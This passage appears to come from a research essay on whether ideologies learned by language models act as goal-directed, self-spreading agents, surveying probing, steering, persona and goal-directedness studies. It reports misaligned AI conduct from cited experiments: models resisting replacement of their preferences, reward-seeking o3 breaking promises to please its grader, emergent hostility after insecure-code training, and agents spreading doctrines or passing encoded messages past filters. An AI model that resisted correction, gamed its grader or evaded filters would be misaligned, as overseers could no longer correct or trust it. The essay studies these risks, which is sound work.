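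Researchers often find a direction by training a probe, a simple formula that multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results. They adjust the weights until the total predicts a label, such as a writer's party, then test the probe on new examples. They can also find a direction by subtracting the average activations for one group of texts from the average for another.

Suppose the activations are just two numbers, (2, 1), and the direction is (0.6, 0.8). The score along the direction is 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2. To remove the direction, researchers subtract 2 × (0.6, 0.8) from the activations, which leaves (0.8, −0.6) and a score of zero. To steer the model, they might instead add 3 × (0.6, 0.8) to the original activations, which gives (3.8, 3.4) and a score of 5.

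A successful probe shows that the activations contain some information, but the model may not use it. Similarly, a mechanic could estimate a car's speed from the wind noise, but silencing the noise wouldn't slow the car. If steering along a direction in the activations or removing it changes what the model writes, the direction has a causal effect. But a large enough push in any direction will disrupt the model, so the change has to be specific and, ideally, larger than a random push of the same size would produce.

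### A left–right axis

For *Linear Representations of Political Perspective Emerge in Large Language Models*, Kim, Evans and Schein (2025) had three small, now-obsolete models write the openings of statements as if they were each of 552 American politicians. Political scientists score these politicians from liberal to conservative based on their votes. The team trained a separate probe to predict these scores from each of a model's attention heads, which are components that combine information from different parts of a text (Llama 2 7B has 1,024). In each model, the best probe's ranking of politicians it hadn't seen had a correlation of about 0.85 with the ranking based on their votes. When the team shuffled the scores, the correlation was about 0.15.

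Kim and colleagues checked whether the models had simply memorised the scores along with the politicians' names. They applied the same probes, without retraining, while the models imitated 400 news outlets. The probes' predictions still correlated with human ratings of the outlets' slant, at between 0.72 and 0.80.

The team then steered the models while they wrote 1,134 short essays on nine issues. Steering strength correlated with the essays' slant at about 0.61 in Llama 2 and just under 0.4 in the other two models. The effect was most reliable for immigration and abortion, and weaker for free speech and trust in science, but essays on every issue moved in the expected direction. Since one intervention shifted the models' statements on both abortion and gun control, those statements must share some cause.

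That common cause could be a writer's position on a single political scale rather than a doctrine. Americans' views on abortion, taxes and the climate tend to go together, so a model can predict a good deal of political writing by tracking that position. Kim and colleagues warn that a single scale may describe politics in less polarised countries poorly.

*The Amplifying Mirror* (Tam, 2026) found a similar direction in Llama 3.1 8B, using 190,491 tweets by members of Congress. A probe on the eighteenth layer scored a random Republican tweet higher than a random Democratic one about 94.5% of the time. When Tam asked the model which party a tweet came from, it was right only 64.4% of the time, partly because many tweets, such as one wishing readers a happy Festivus, contain no clue.

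Tam also had the model complete 150 sentences on contested subjects while pushing it along this direction. Pushed left, the model wrote that Medicare for All would be "more equitable and effective". Pushed right, it wrote that the policy would be "a nightmare for taxpayers", and attributed the phrase to a real Republican congressman who apparently never said it. The direction therefore affects which authorities the model cites as well as which side it takes. But the side didn't always change. The model opposed repealing Obamacare in both versions, quoting a Democratic senator in one and citing medical charities in the other.

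With the direction removed, the model described Bernie Sanders neutrally, but it still criticised Medicare for All in conservative terms and defended Obamacare in liberal ones. If that direction held all of the model's partisanship, removing it should have made both policy answers neutral. That one stayed conservative and the other liberal looks more like the result of separate associations with each subject, though these are only a few examples. Tam also points out that later layers may restore what was removed from one layer.

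Tam has another reason to think that partisanship takes up more than one dimension. The direction between the average Republican and average Democratic activations separates the parties much less well than the trained probe does (71.5% versus 94.5%). This is weak evidence, because a trained probe also learns to discount variation unrelated to party, which would improve its score even if the partisan difference lay along a single line.

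### An axis is not a network

A libertarian and a religious traditionalist might have the same left–right score but disagree about drugs, marriage and the purpose of government. The score also leaves out their reasons. Joseph and colleagues cite a tweet, written after the murder of George Floyd, arguing that more racism can't fix racism. It could be classed as right-wing, but it makes more sense as part of a colourblind ideology, which has its own account of what racism is and how society should respond.

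*Fine-Grained Interpretation of Political Opinions in Large Language Models*, by Hu, Yang and colleagues, looks for separate directions for different dimensions of political opinion, because a single axis can mix them up. In *Probing Political Ideology in Large Language Models*, Zhang steered a model along directions learned from politicians' voting records. The steering also affected how the model judged whether a text was biased, but it carried over less well to simulating how people would vote. These results suggest that a model has several partly connected structures for an ideology, rather than one that controls all of it.

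*Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models* (2025) reports that steering selected attention heads shifted models' political answers in several languages and across rephrasings of the questions. This is some evidence for a representation of political outlook that different languages and wordings share.

Another approach uses a sparse autoencoder, a second network that describes a model's activations as combinations of a few features from a large dictionary. *The Neutral Mask* (2026) analyses the partisan axis using a dictionary of 32,768 features, of which only 64 are active at a time. It argues that training a model to behave well leaves this partisan structure intact. But a list of features doesn't show how they are connected, so researchers would also have to change one feature and see whether the others respond.

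Kabir (2025), in *When Models Refuse*, used such dictionaries to measure what he calls ideological depth. He considers a model deep if it can adopt different political positions without refusing and has many internal features for political ideas. He compared Llama 3.1 8B with Gemma 2 9B, a Google model of similar size, on 126 political statements covering 12 topics. Gemma readily took on both liberal and conservative roles, while Llama often refused to answer as a conservative. Gemma also had on average 7.3 times as many active features per statement. When Kabir removed 71 of Gemma's most important political features, it refused much more often.

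Kabir concludes that a model may refuse because it lacks the concepts it needs, not because its developers trained it to refuse. But Tam got conservative text out of the same Llama model by having it complete sentences, so the refusals may have had more to do with how Kabir asked. The larger number of features in Gemma is also hard to interpret, because the two models have separately trained dictionaries and a feature that responds to a political statement may not be political.

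The removal experiment shows that these features affect Gemma's answers, but its outcome doesn't support the idea that they form a connected ideology. If a doctrine's parts depended on one another, removing its central idea should make the model's views on related subjects change or become inconsistent. Gemma mostly gave generic, cautious replies instead, which could happen whether the 71 features were connected or had unrelated functions. Removing 71 features unrelated to politics would be a useful comparison.

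### Rawls and Nozick among the triangles

Models can also play a political role by recognising the words that go with it. *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026) reports that larger models take on assigned political personas more fully than smaller ones and make better use of detailed descriptions. But it cautions that models may be responding to patterns in labels and wording without representing an ideology as a person does.

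Memorised wording is less useful when a model has to apply an ideology to a situation nobody has written about. In *Triangles, Justice, and AI*, Asghari and Biały invented a world of sentient flat shapes. Shapes with fewer angles get onto its Highest Council more easily, and no shape chooses how many angles it has. They asked seven models how to make this world just according to John Rawls, who allowed inequalities only if they benefit the worst off, and according to Robert Nozick, who accepted any inequality that arose without violating anyone's rights. They graded the answers as they would grade students' essays.

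| Model | Applied Rawls | Applied Nozick |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | Yes | Yes |
| Gemma 2 27B | Yes | Yes |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Yes | No |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Yes | No |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Partly | No |
| QwQ 32B | Yes | Yes |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | No | Yes |

QwQ, a model trained to reason at length, gave the best answers. For Rawls, it first proposed compensating the shapes that have more angles, then wrote that a council full of triangles could be acceptable if its policies helped the pentagons and hexagons. For Nozick, it wrote that the unequal council could be just if no shape's rights had been violated. Qwen 2.5 7B gave the weakest answer, which attributed Rawls's main principle to Nozick and then mixed the two theories.

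Asghari and Biały think this is evidence that some models contain something like a map of each theory's concepts. Gemma 2 27B's result supports their view, because the model described Nozick's theory poorly but applied it correctly, which is hard to do by repeating memorized passages. They acknowledge that outputs are only partial evidence and that researchers still need to look inside the models. The study used only one scenario, and its models are from 2024 and now obsolete.

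If QwQ does contain two such maps, neither consistently controls its answers, since the same weights produced an egalitarian answer or a libertarian one depending on a name in the question. Similarly, a student can understand and argue for both Rawls's and Nozick's theories without being committed to either. For an ideology to act as an agent, its ideas would have to be connected and also direct the model's behaviour when nobody has asked for them.

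### Why narrow training can have broad effects

The insecure-code experiment by Betley and colleagues, described earlier and published in *Nature* in 2026, is the clearest evidence that a model's values can change together. Researchers call the model's resulting hostility on unrelated subjects emergent misalignment.

A simple model shows why such a broad change points to a shared structure. Suppose that a number *y* measures how hostile the model's answers are on a topic. It is the sum of a part specific to topic *i*, called *b*, and a part *z* that all topics share:

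y<sub>i</sub> = b<sub>i</sub> + kz

The number *k* measures how much the answers depend on the shared part. Training changes each adjustable number in proportion to its effect on the answer. A small training step of size η on topic 1 therefore raises b<sub>1</sub> by η and *z* by ηk. The answer on topic 1 changes by η(1 + k²), and the answer on every other topic changes by ηk², even though the training examples didn't mention those topics. The change elsewhere, as a fraction of the change on topic 1, is:

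k² / (1 + k²)

If *k* is 0, nothing else changes. If *k* is 1, the other topics change half as much as the one in the training examples, and if *k* is 3, they change 90% as much. Real models have many overlapping parts instead of one *z*, but the reasoning is similar. If training on code changes answers about power and violence, it must have altered something that all these answers depend on.

Other researchers have found directions that fit this description. Yoo, Rozen and Harris (2026) report in *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* that Wang and colleagues (2025) observed the broad change as a shift along directions that represent personas. Chen and colleagues (2025) found directions, which they call persona vectors, for individual traits such as sycophancy and a tendency to make things up, and used them to monitor and steer models.

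The names suggest that the shared structure is a character, and the insecure-code case offers a good argument for this. A malicious person might both write insecure code and try to take over the world, but no familiar doctrine recommends both. The broad change also didn't occur when the user had asked for the insecure code, as the persona-selection view would predict, even though the code would have carried the same doctrine in both cases, if it carried any.

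A model might still learn an ideology as one thing, separate from the people who believe in it. To test this, researchers could invent a sect whose rules about diet and inheritance follow from one principle, and whose members all happen to enjoy sailing. They would train a model on writing by and about the sect, then train it further on the dietary rule alone. If the model's answers also moved towards the sect's view of inheritance but did not become more favourable to sailing, the model would have learned the doctrine separately from its believers. If its answers changed on both subjects, it would probably have learned to imitate a typical member.

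### A map of characters

Models seem to represent characters in an organised way in their activations. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) told three models to play 275 roles, including a consultant, a prophet and a hive. For each role, they collected 1,200 answers to questions that different characters would answer differently, and averaged the activations from the answers that stayed in role. They then looked for the main dimensions along which these averages differed. Depending on the model, 4 to 19 dimensions accounted for 70% of the differences between characters.

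In all three models, the most important dimension ran from roles similar to the default helpful Assistant, such as a reviewer or consultant, to fantastical ones, such as a bard or ghost. The Assistant itself was almost at the first end. Only Gemma 2 27B had an available version from before post-training, and the dimensions in that version were nearly identical. The model had therefore learned much of this arrangement of roles from human writing, before its developers trained it to be an assistant.

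The Assistant Axis is Lu and colleagues' name for the direction between the average role and the default Assistant. Steering a model away from the Assistant made it more likely to say it was something else, and stronger steering often produced mystical, theatrical speech. Models also drifted away from the Assistant during ordinary conversations, especially when users were emotionally vulnerable or pressed a model to reflect on its own workings. Many of the people who reported Spiral Personas had conversations like that. The experiment didn't include GPT-4o, but if its personas were arranged similarly, its users could have elicited the same mystical speech without any text passing between them.

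In Gemma and Llama, the zealot was one of the five roles least like the Assistant, but its place on the map doesn't show what a zealot believes, because people can be zealous about almost anything. The dimensions that distinguish characters accounted for only 19% to 34% of the variation in activations during ordinary chats. Lu and colleagues think the rest probably concerns content and syntax, so a model could represent a particular doctrine there, separately from a character's fervour.

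Even the Assistant is represented somewhat differently across languages. Yoo and colleagues repeated the procedure in 31 languages with Qwen3 32B and measured how closely each language's Assistant Axis matched the English one, on a scale where 1 means that two directions are identical and 0 means that they are at right angles. Spanish scored 0.911 and Swahili only 0.378, although two separate estimates of the Swahili axis matched each other at 0.886. The practical difference was small, since steering away from the Assistant along a language's own axis raised the rate of harmful assistance only 2.1 percentage points more than steering along the English axis did. Still, if a character that developers deliberately trained varies this much, an ideology that the model picked up incidentally may vary more.

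### The "viral" direction

*Mind Viruses* comes closest to looking for a self-spreading pattern inside a model. Papadopoulos and colleagues bred texts through selection and found that the recurring themes came mostly from what the model writing them already associated with self-spreading ideas. To trace the themes, they asked the model that wrote the original texts for new ones, which did not go through selection. They used the original request and then a reworded one that avoided hints such as mentions of memory loss.

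| Theme | New texts, reworded request | New texts, original request | Texts that spread well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resonance, echoes, mirrors | 23% | 29% | 22% |
| Protocols and order | 99% | 85% | 93% |
| Consciousness and persistence | 53% | 96% | 99% |
| Fake technical language | 75% | 36% | 45% |
| Science-fiction "nodes" | 85% | 86% | 79% |
| A coming convergence | 45% | 50% | 14% |

No theme is more than nine percentage points more common in the last column than in the one before it, and convergence is much rarer. Rewording the request affected some themes more than selection did.

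When the team had a model rewrite the texts without these themes, the harmful doctrines in particular spread less well on average. The team suggests that mystical language may make a harmful doctrine more acceptable to agents, or may remind them of spreading things. But the themes weren't necessary, since some texts that the team bred to avoid them spread well, and one text spread better after the rewrite.

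To see how models represent the themes, the team paired themed texts with plain versions that had the same belief and the same instruction to spread it. They gave both versions to Gemma 3 27B and Qwen 3.5 32B, then subtracted the average activations for the plain texts from those for the themed ones to get a "viral" direction for each model. They compared each direction with known directions for emotions and personas. In both models, the closest personas included an oracle, an echo and an "eldritch" being, and the closest emotions included melancholy. The closest personas also included a prophet in Gemma and an egregore in Qwen.

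In this list, "egregore" is the name of one of the characters that researchers ask models to play, so the result doesn't show that the team found an egregore inside Qwen. The method also removes any particular creed as far as possible, because both texts in a pair express the same belief and subtraction cancels what they share. This leaves mainly a way of speaking, which could go with a love of whales or a belief in national supremacy.

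This way of speaking seems to affect behaviour. The team gave each model a passion or belief and a tool for messaging other agents, then asked what it wanted to do. A Gemma agent given a love of books planned to write a file of recommendations when it wasn't steered, but messaged another agent to recommend the novel *Piranesi* when it was. Both models sent messages substantially more often as the steering became stronger, until Gemma's output became incoherent.

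The team warns that the themed texts may also have urged agents more strongly to spread the message. If so, the direction would partly represent that urging, and steering along it would make models send more messages even if the mystical language had no effect. Steering also showed that the models contacted others more, but not that the others adopted their beliefs.

Another explanation is that the direction mostly points away from the Assistant. In Qwen, students and assistants were among the personas the direction least resembled, and Lu and colleagues found that steering away from the Assistant can produce mystical speech by itself. Researchers could check this by steering the same agents away from the Assistant by an equal amount and counting their messages. If the message counts rose just as much, the "viral" direction would have no special connection with spreading ideas.

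## Does a learned ideology pursue ends?

A model that messages other agents more often when researchers steer it may be acting only by reflex. To pass James's test, it would have to find another way to the same end when its usual one was blocked. Several teams have made this test quantitative. They designed their methods with mice, thermostats and trained AI systems in mind, but the methods also show how much evidence it would take to conclude that an ideology has ends of its own.

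### Agent or device?

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, compared two ways of describing a system. A device description lists how the system responds to each input. An agent description names a goal and predicts the actions that would best achieve it, with some allowance for mistakes. An observer who starts with even odds calculates how probable each kind of description makes the observed behaviour, then applies Bayes' rule:

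P(agent | behaviour) = P(behaviour | agent) / (P(behaviour | agent) + P(behaviour | device))

They tried this on a triangle that moved around a small maze with four coloured balloons in it. Each candidate agent had the goal of reaching one of the balloons. The candidate devices based each move on the previous move and whatever was directly ahead. When the triangle went straight to the magenta balloon, the agent description made its path about 940 times as probable as the device description did. When it simply turned at walls, the device rule "turn if there is a wall ahead" predicted its path much better than the agent description did, though an onlooker might have said that the triangle wanted to avoid walls.

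The result depends on which agents and devices the observer considers. For example, one path led towards a magenta balloon, then turned towards a green one. The device description was far more probable if every candidate agent had to keep a single goal throughout, but the agent description was far more probable if agents could occasionally change goals.

A system doesn't have to plan ahead to count as an agent by this method. One of the networks in the Go program AlphaGo plays well just by reacting to each position. Orseau and colleagues point out that a device description of it would be a long list of seemingly arbitrary numbers, while "it wants to win" is very short. So Shalizi's observation that a language model only turns text into more text wouldn't settle whether the model has goals.

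### The odds for a creed

Suppose researchers put a model that promotes a creed into ten situations where its usual way of doing so no longer works. If promoting the creed is a goal, the model finds a new route to the same end with probability 0.8 each time. If it is a habit, something that looks like a new route turns up with probability 0.2. Each success multiplies the odds in favour of a goal by 0.8/0.2 = 4, and each failure divides them by 4. Seven successes and three failures therefore multiply the odds by 4<sup>7</sup>/4<sup>3</sup>, or 256, while five of each leave them unchanged.

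Even odds would be a generous starting point because most of what a model has learned isn't a goal, so the last column of this table starts from odds of 1 to 1,000.

| New routes found in ten situations | Odds from the evidence alone | Probability of a goal, starting from 1 to 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 to 1 | 0.1% |
| 6 | 16 to 1 | 1.6% |
| 7 | 256 to 1 | 20% |
| 8 | 4,096 to 1 | 80% |
| 9 | 65,536 to 1 | 98% |

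The figure of 0.2 for a habit matters as much as the starting odds. Language models are trained on many stories about banned pamphlets and coded hymns, and a model might imitate those stories without having any lasting goal. If that raises the habit's figure to 0.6, seven successes and three failures give (0.8/0.6)<sup>7</sup> × (0.2/0.4)<sup>3</sup>, or about 0.94, which slightly favours the habit. The calculation also treats the ten situations as independent. If they are ten versions of one filter and the same euphemism gets past them all, the ten successes are little more evidence than one.

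### Reversing the effects

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines agents as systems that would act differently if their actions affected the world differently. In the paper's example, a mouse stands in the middle of three squares, with cheese on the right 90% of the time and on the left otherwise. The floor is icy, so the mouse slides the wrong way 25% of the time. Heading right therefore gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7. If someone changes the ice so that the mouse slides the wrong way 75% of the time, heading right succeeds only 30% of the time. A mouse that wants cheese and has had a chance to learn about the change will now head left. By contrast, a rock that happens to block a pipe won't do anything different if the pipe gets wider.

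A similar test, in which preaching has the reverse of its usual effect, would distinguish the goal of spreading a creed from mere devotion to it. Suppose an agent on a discussion board can see from the replies that praising the creed drives readers away, while criticising it makes them curious. If the agent aims to spread the creed, it should switch from praise to criticism. An agent that praises the creed only out of habit would continue, and a sincere believer might too, since it may care more about telling the truth than about how many people accept it.

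Kenton and colleagues found that some systems count as agents only when considered together with the process that made them. A thermostat won't adapt if somebody rewires the heater to cool the room, so it isn't an agent by their definition. But its designers would have built it differently had they known, so the thermostat and its designers together count as an agent. For the same reason, they generally count a reinforcement-learning process as an agent but not the finished policy it produces. A language model's weights are also fixed after training, but the model can respond to what it reads, so it could meet their definition within a single conversation.

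A creed is formed partly by selection among its variants. If we count that selection as part of the system, many lineages of ideas would be agents by this definition, including the slogan that survived a website's ban in misspelled form. This is the most favourable reading of the memeticists' claim, but it does little to show that ideas act as agents inside a model, because a copy of the slogan there doesn't gain the ability to look for a way round the ban.

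### A score for goal-directedness

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, wanted a matter of degree rather than a yes or no. Following Dennett, they measure how much it helps to predict a system's behaviour if we suppose that it pursues a given goal. In words, their maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG) is the accuracy of the best prediction based on the goal, minus the accuracy of a random guess. In symbols:

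MEG<sub>U</sub>(π) = max<sub>q</sub> E<sub>π</sub>( Σ<sub>D</sub> ( log q(D | Pa<sub>D</sub>) − log(1/|D|) ) )

Here U is the goal, given as a score for each outcome, and π is the system's actual behaviour. D is a decision, |D| is the number of options, and Pa<sub>D</sub> is the information the system has when it chooses. E<sub>π</sub> is an average over what the system actually does. The candidate predictions, q, cover every level of competence at pursuing the goal. Each is as random as its level of competence allows, hence the term "maximum entropy".

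If a mouse moves towards the cheese 80% of the time, the best prediction gives that move a probability of 0.8. The prediction's average log probability is 0.8 log 0.8 + 0.2 log 0.2, or −0.50. A random guess between two directions scores log 0.5, or −0.69. The mouse's goal-directedness is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always moves towards the cheese scores 0.69, and one that moves at random scores 0. A system also scores 0 for any outcome it can't affect.

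Suppose an agent can promote a creed through four channels, only one of which is open at any time. If the open channel is always private messaging, an agent that sends only private messages gets the highest possible score, log 4, or about 1.39. Now suppose the open channel changes at random and the agent can see which one it is. If it still sends only private messages, it gets through just a quarter of the time and its score falls to 0. The agent behaves the same way in both cases, so researchers can conclude little from a high score unless they have varied the circumstances.

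Success at an easy goal is also weak evidence that a system is pursuing it. In one small grid world, MacDermott and colleagues enlarged the target from one square to three, and an ideal player's score fell from 37.8 to 16.8 because many more ways of playing would succeed. Similarly, a creed's spread among people who already half believe it is weak evidence that it pursues its own spread. They also warn against scoring a language model on the text it writes, because with enough freedom in choosing the goal, any consistent system gets a perfect score for pursuing the goal of doing whatever it does. For an ideology, the outcome to measure would be something like how many other agents come to hold it.

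### Checking behaviour against beliefs

An agent that fails to find a new route may have a goal but misunderstand its situation. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) therefore looked at what a model seemed to believe as well as what it did. They had GPT-OSS-20B, a small open model from OpenAI, move through mazes one step at a time towards a goal square. The mazes ranged from 7 × 7 to 15 × 15 squares, and the model could see each one in full.

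The model made more mistakes in larger and more crowded mazes, but rotating a maze or swapping its start and finish made no significant difference. When it needed a key to unlock a door on the way, it succeeded every time. When the team removed the door but left the now useless key, the model still picked it up in 17% of attempts, and 75% of its wasted moves were towards the key. The team suspects the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games.

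If a model's training text often treats converting people to a creed as an achievement, the model might similarly drift towards making converts whenever the chance arises, without pursuing converts as an end. Someone who looked only at the drift could easily mistake it for a goal.

The team then trained a probe to infer the model's internal map of the maze, square by square, from its activations. The probe's map matched the real maze on around 70% of squares and placed the goal within two squares of its true position on average. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were mistakes in the real maze would have been correct on the probe's map. This suggests that the model was often moving toward the goal based on an inaccurate map, though some of these matches must be luck, since there are only four possible moves. Overall, the model's moves fitted the real maze better than the probe's map, so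 that map was only a rough guide to whatever the model was using.

Arghal and colleagues also tried to change the model's moves by replacing some of its activations with those from a different maze. Replacing them in a single layer had no effect. The moves changed only when the team replaced them in every layer at once, and only at certain places in the text. So it is still unclear which of the structures they could read actually guide the model. The team also knew the goal in advance because they had written it into the instructions, but researchers studying an ideology would have to work out the goal as well.

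### Can anyone measure this objectively?

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, partly because goals have no fixed level of detail. A mouse that runs to some cheese may want that piece, any cheese, any food, or to keep the cheese from another mouse. Observing it more closely rules out some of these, but finer distinctions always remain.

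They also doubt that researchers can find goals by looking inside a system. Two systems can pursue the same goal by different internal means. Part of a goal can also lie outside the system, as when a mouse is directed towards cheese but knows only that it is looking for something yellow. To show the difficulty, they trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, and tried to tell from each network's weights which task it had learned, but did no better than chance.

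In practice, the calculations also soon become unmanageable when agents interact. If two mice compete for the cheese, for example, each has to guess what the other will do. A creed that passes among many agents raises the same problem. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that a measurement of goal-directedness describes only how well a particular model of agents fits a system, and they recommend observing AI systems in realistic simulations instead.

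The experiment with 1,000 networks shows that goals are hard to read from the weights of separately trained networks. It is a weaker objection than it looks, because researchers in the maze study located the goal fairly well from one model's activations. The problem of detail is more serious, and the best reply to it comes from a paper that accepts most of the premises. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) argues that any measurement of agency depends on a reference frame made up of four prior choices: where the system's boundary lies, what counts as the source of its actions, which goals are meaningful, and which changes in behaviour count as adapting. Without such choices, we could say that a rock has the goal of convincing everyone that it is a rock. Speed also depends on a reference frame, yet people who agree on the frame can measure it and get the same answer.

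*A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) objects that this makes agency a property of the observer's perspective instead of the system. The objection is fair if the aim is to sort everything into agents and non-agents. But a developer who wants to know whether a filter will stop a creed has a narrower question. If the developer defines beforehand what counts as the creed and what counts as spreading it, anyone can check whether the model still spreads it in another way. Rajcic and Søgaard themselves accept such measures as useful tools, provided researchers are open about their assumptions.

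Those assumptions matter a lot for an ideology. In the *Mind Viruses* chains where the doctrine dissolved while the spread continued, the ideology would have succeeded if judged by messages passed on but failed if judged by number of believers. Researchers who chose between these measures after seeing the results could find a goal in almost any chain.

### Whose end is it?

Suppose a model kept finding new ways to spread a creed. Four different causes could produce the same text. The model might be following an instruction in its context, or playing a persona who wants converts. The model itself might have a goal, such as winning approval, that the creed happens to serve, or the creed might have an end of its own.

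Researchers can usually assume that animals have a few basic drives, such as feeding and mating. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) points out that it is unclear which drives, if any, to assume in a language model. In ordinary conversation, there is also little difference between what a model does and what it says. Studying models that use tools may help, because their actions can contradict their words.

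Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, separated two goals that normally lead to the same behaviour: satisfying the grader that scores a model's work and satisfying the company's leaders. They trained two copies of a model on different sets of invented documents. In one set, the automatic grader rewards finishing the task, while the leaders prefer honesty. The other set reverses these preferences. They then gave each copy a coding task that it could finish only by breaking a promise. A late version of OpenAI's o3, from a training run without safety training, broke the promise 87% of the time after learning that the grader rewarded finishing, and 9% of the time after learning that it rewarded honesty. For an earlier version, the figures were 40% and 24%. The late version was therefore acting largely on what it believed the grader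 rewarded.

The same method could test whether a model acts to spread a creed. Researchers would use documents to teach one copy of the model that long manifestos win converts but annoy users, and another copy that long manifestos please users but put people off the creed. If the first copy wrote more manifestos than the second, its behaviour would depend on what spreads the creed rather than on what pleases users. Researchers could repeat the comparison with whatever a persona or developer is supposed to want.

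This still wouldn't show that the creed's spread was the final aim. Højmark and colleagues don't try to distinguish a model that seeks reward for its own sake from one that seeks it to protect some other goal. The distinction is hard to draw because, as MacDermott and colleagues proved, a system that can affect a final outcome only through an intermediate one scores at least as high for pursuing the intermediate outcome as for pursuing the final one. For example, a lonely persona that can find company only by making converts will look at least as keen on conversion as on company. To tell which is its final aim, researchers would have to give it friends who don't share the creed and see whether it stops preaching.

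Even then, the answer may depend on how finely we describe the system. Kenton and colleagues analyse a common type of learning system with two parts, a critic that predicts how much reward each action will bring and an actor that uses those predictions to choose actions. In a detailed description, the critic aims only to predict accurately and the actor only to follow the predictions. In a less detailed one, the two form a single agent that aims at reward. A creed and the models that carry it might likewise together pursue an end that neither pursues alone, which is roughly what Kulveit means by an egregore.

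Their procedure treats a person and a robot as one agent when they share exactly the same goal. A devout persona and a creed with an interest in spreading would also share a goal, so the procedure couldn't tell them apart. Similarly, if a model's weights contained a lasting goal of spreading a creed, we could attribute that goal to the model or to the creed. Attributing it to the creed would be useful only if it helped us predict something we couldn't predict otherwise, for example that unrelated models carrying the creed would cooperate, or would sacrifice their other aims for it.

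### Five signs

No single observation would settle the matter, but five signs together would leave the rival explanations with little to explain.

| Sign | Explanation it would weaken | Evidence so far | Result that would count against agency |
|---|---|---|---|
| The creed spreads though nothing asks the model to spread it | An instruction in context | Observed for cheating and simple preferences, but not clearly for a doctrine | Spread stops when the request is gone |
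| The model finds new means when the usual one is blocked | A habit | Not tested for a doctrine | The model repeats the old means or drops the subject |
| Different personas serve the same end | A persona's own aim | Not tested without instructions | Only personas who believe the creed promote it |
| Carriers defend the creed against revision | A belief held without any stake in its survival | Observed for goals and preferences in hypothetical choices | Carriers accept changes to the creed as readily as any others |
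| All of these disappear when researchers remove one internal structure | A collection of separate habits | Not tested | Each sign depends on a different structure |

Researchers have come closest to observing the first sign. Cheating spread among Vaid's agents, and preferences spread in *Subliminal Learning*, without any request to pass them on, but neither is a connected set of beliefs. In *Mind Viruses*, only the first agent had instructions to spread the doctrine. In one run, it recruited another agent to a whale project, and that agent then messaged others about the project. But telling colleagues about a project is normal in a team, and the first agent's messages had asked for help. A cleaner test would remove every request and hint of a mission from the doctrine, then compare its spread with that of an equally interesting text about something else.

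Nobody has properly tested whether a doctrine shows the second sign. The first agent in the team of six could only send messages, so it had no other route to find. The chatbot personas that Lopez saw exchanging encoded messages may have been evading something, but their users helped them. Papadopoulos and colleagues tried and failed to breed a pattern that could get past a warning, but they searched for new variants themselves, so the failure is evidence about selection, not about what a carrier would do on its own. An experiment could give a carrier several tools without telling it that its job is to spread the doctrine, then block the tool it uses most and count the alternatives it tries.

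The third sign requires personas with no reason to favour the creed. Some patterns in *Mind Viruses* spread among agents with strong characters, such as a pirate, but those patterns included instructions to spread them, so the result shows only that such agents will follow instructions. The earlier example, in which a physicist, a pirate and a tax adviser all find new ways to promote one creed, would be much better evidence if they had no instructions to do so.

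There is more evidence on defence against revision, though all of it has other explanations. Hao and Ho (2026), in *The Role of Self-Concept in Language Models*, trained five open models on short dialogues about what the word "I" refers to. Some versions learned to identify with their weights, others with their preferences or their objective. The dialogues expressed no wishes and recommended no actions, but versions that identified with their preferences rejected a plan to replace those preferences 24 percentage points more often than the original models did. For versions that identified with their objective, the increase was 8 points. Resistance to other changes mostly fell, so the training hadn't simply made the models more resistant to change in general.

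The versions that identified with their objective also seemed to regard themselves as expendable. They approved their own shutdown 95% of the time if an identical system would replace them, compared with 52% if the replacement was unrelated. Carriers of a self-interested creed should behave the same way, but these models were choosing between options in a written scenario, and their behaviour follows from a belief about what they are. A creed that includes the claim "you are this faith" might gain defenders in the same way, but the models would still be defending it because of their idea of themselves.

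Models can also appear to defend a value when they are only drifting back to an old one. *Model vs. User* (2026) reports that the effects of steering a model towards particular values often faded or reversed during a conversation, though some methods held up against pressure from the user. To show that a model is defending a value, researchers would have to tell it that they were about to change that value and see whether it did anything beforehand, such as saving a copy.

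How strongly an agent's remarks suggest a plan also depends on its doctrine. In one *Mind Viruses* run about the welfare of AI systems, an agent that had begun without the doctrine told another that their ideas would survive in future training data even if the agents themselves didn't. "We are seeding the next generation of models," it wrote. The doctrine was about AI systems' right to continue, so objecting to erasure was part of what the agents had come to believe. The same remark would be stronger evidence of a plan if it came from an agent whose doctrine was about whales.

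The last sign would be that removing one structure ended the spreading, the improvising and the defence together. That would be good evidence that the parts share a purpose, as Okasha's condition requires of an agent. The steering experiments described earlier changed the tone of political essays and the number of messages sent, but they didn't test this combination. The maze study suggests that a negative result could mislead, since a model may store what it needs across many layers, and removing it from one would then change nothing. A positive result could also mislead, because a model that can no longer plan anything will stop spreading the creed too. Researchers would therefore have to check that the model could still pursue other goals afterwards.
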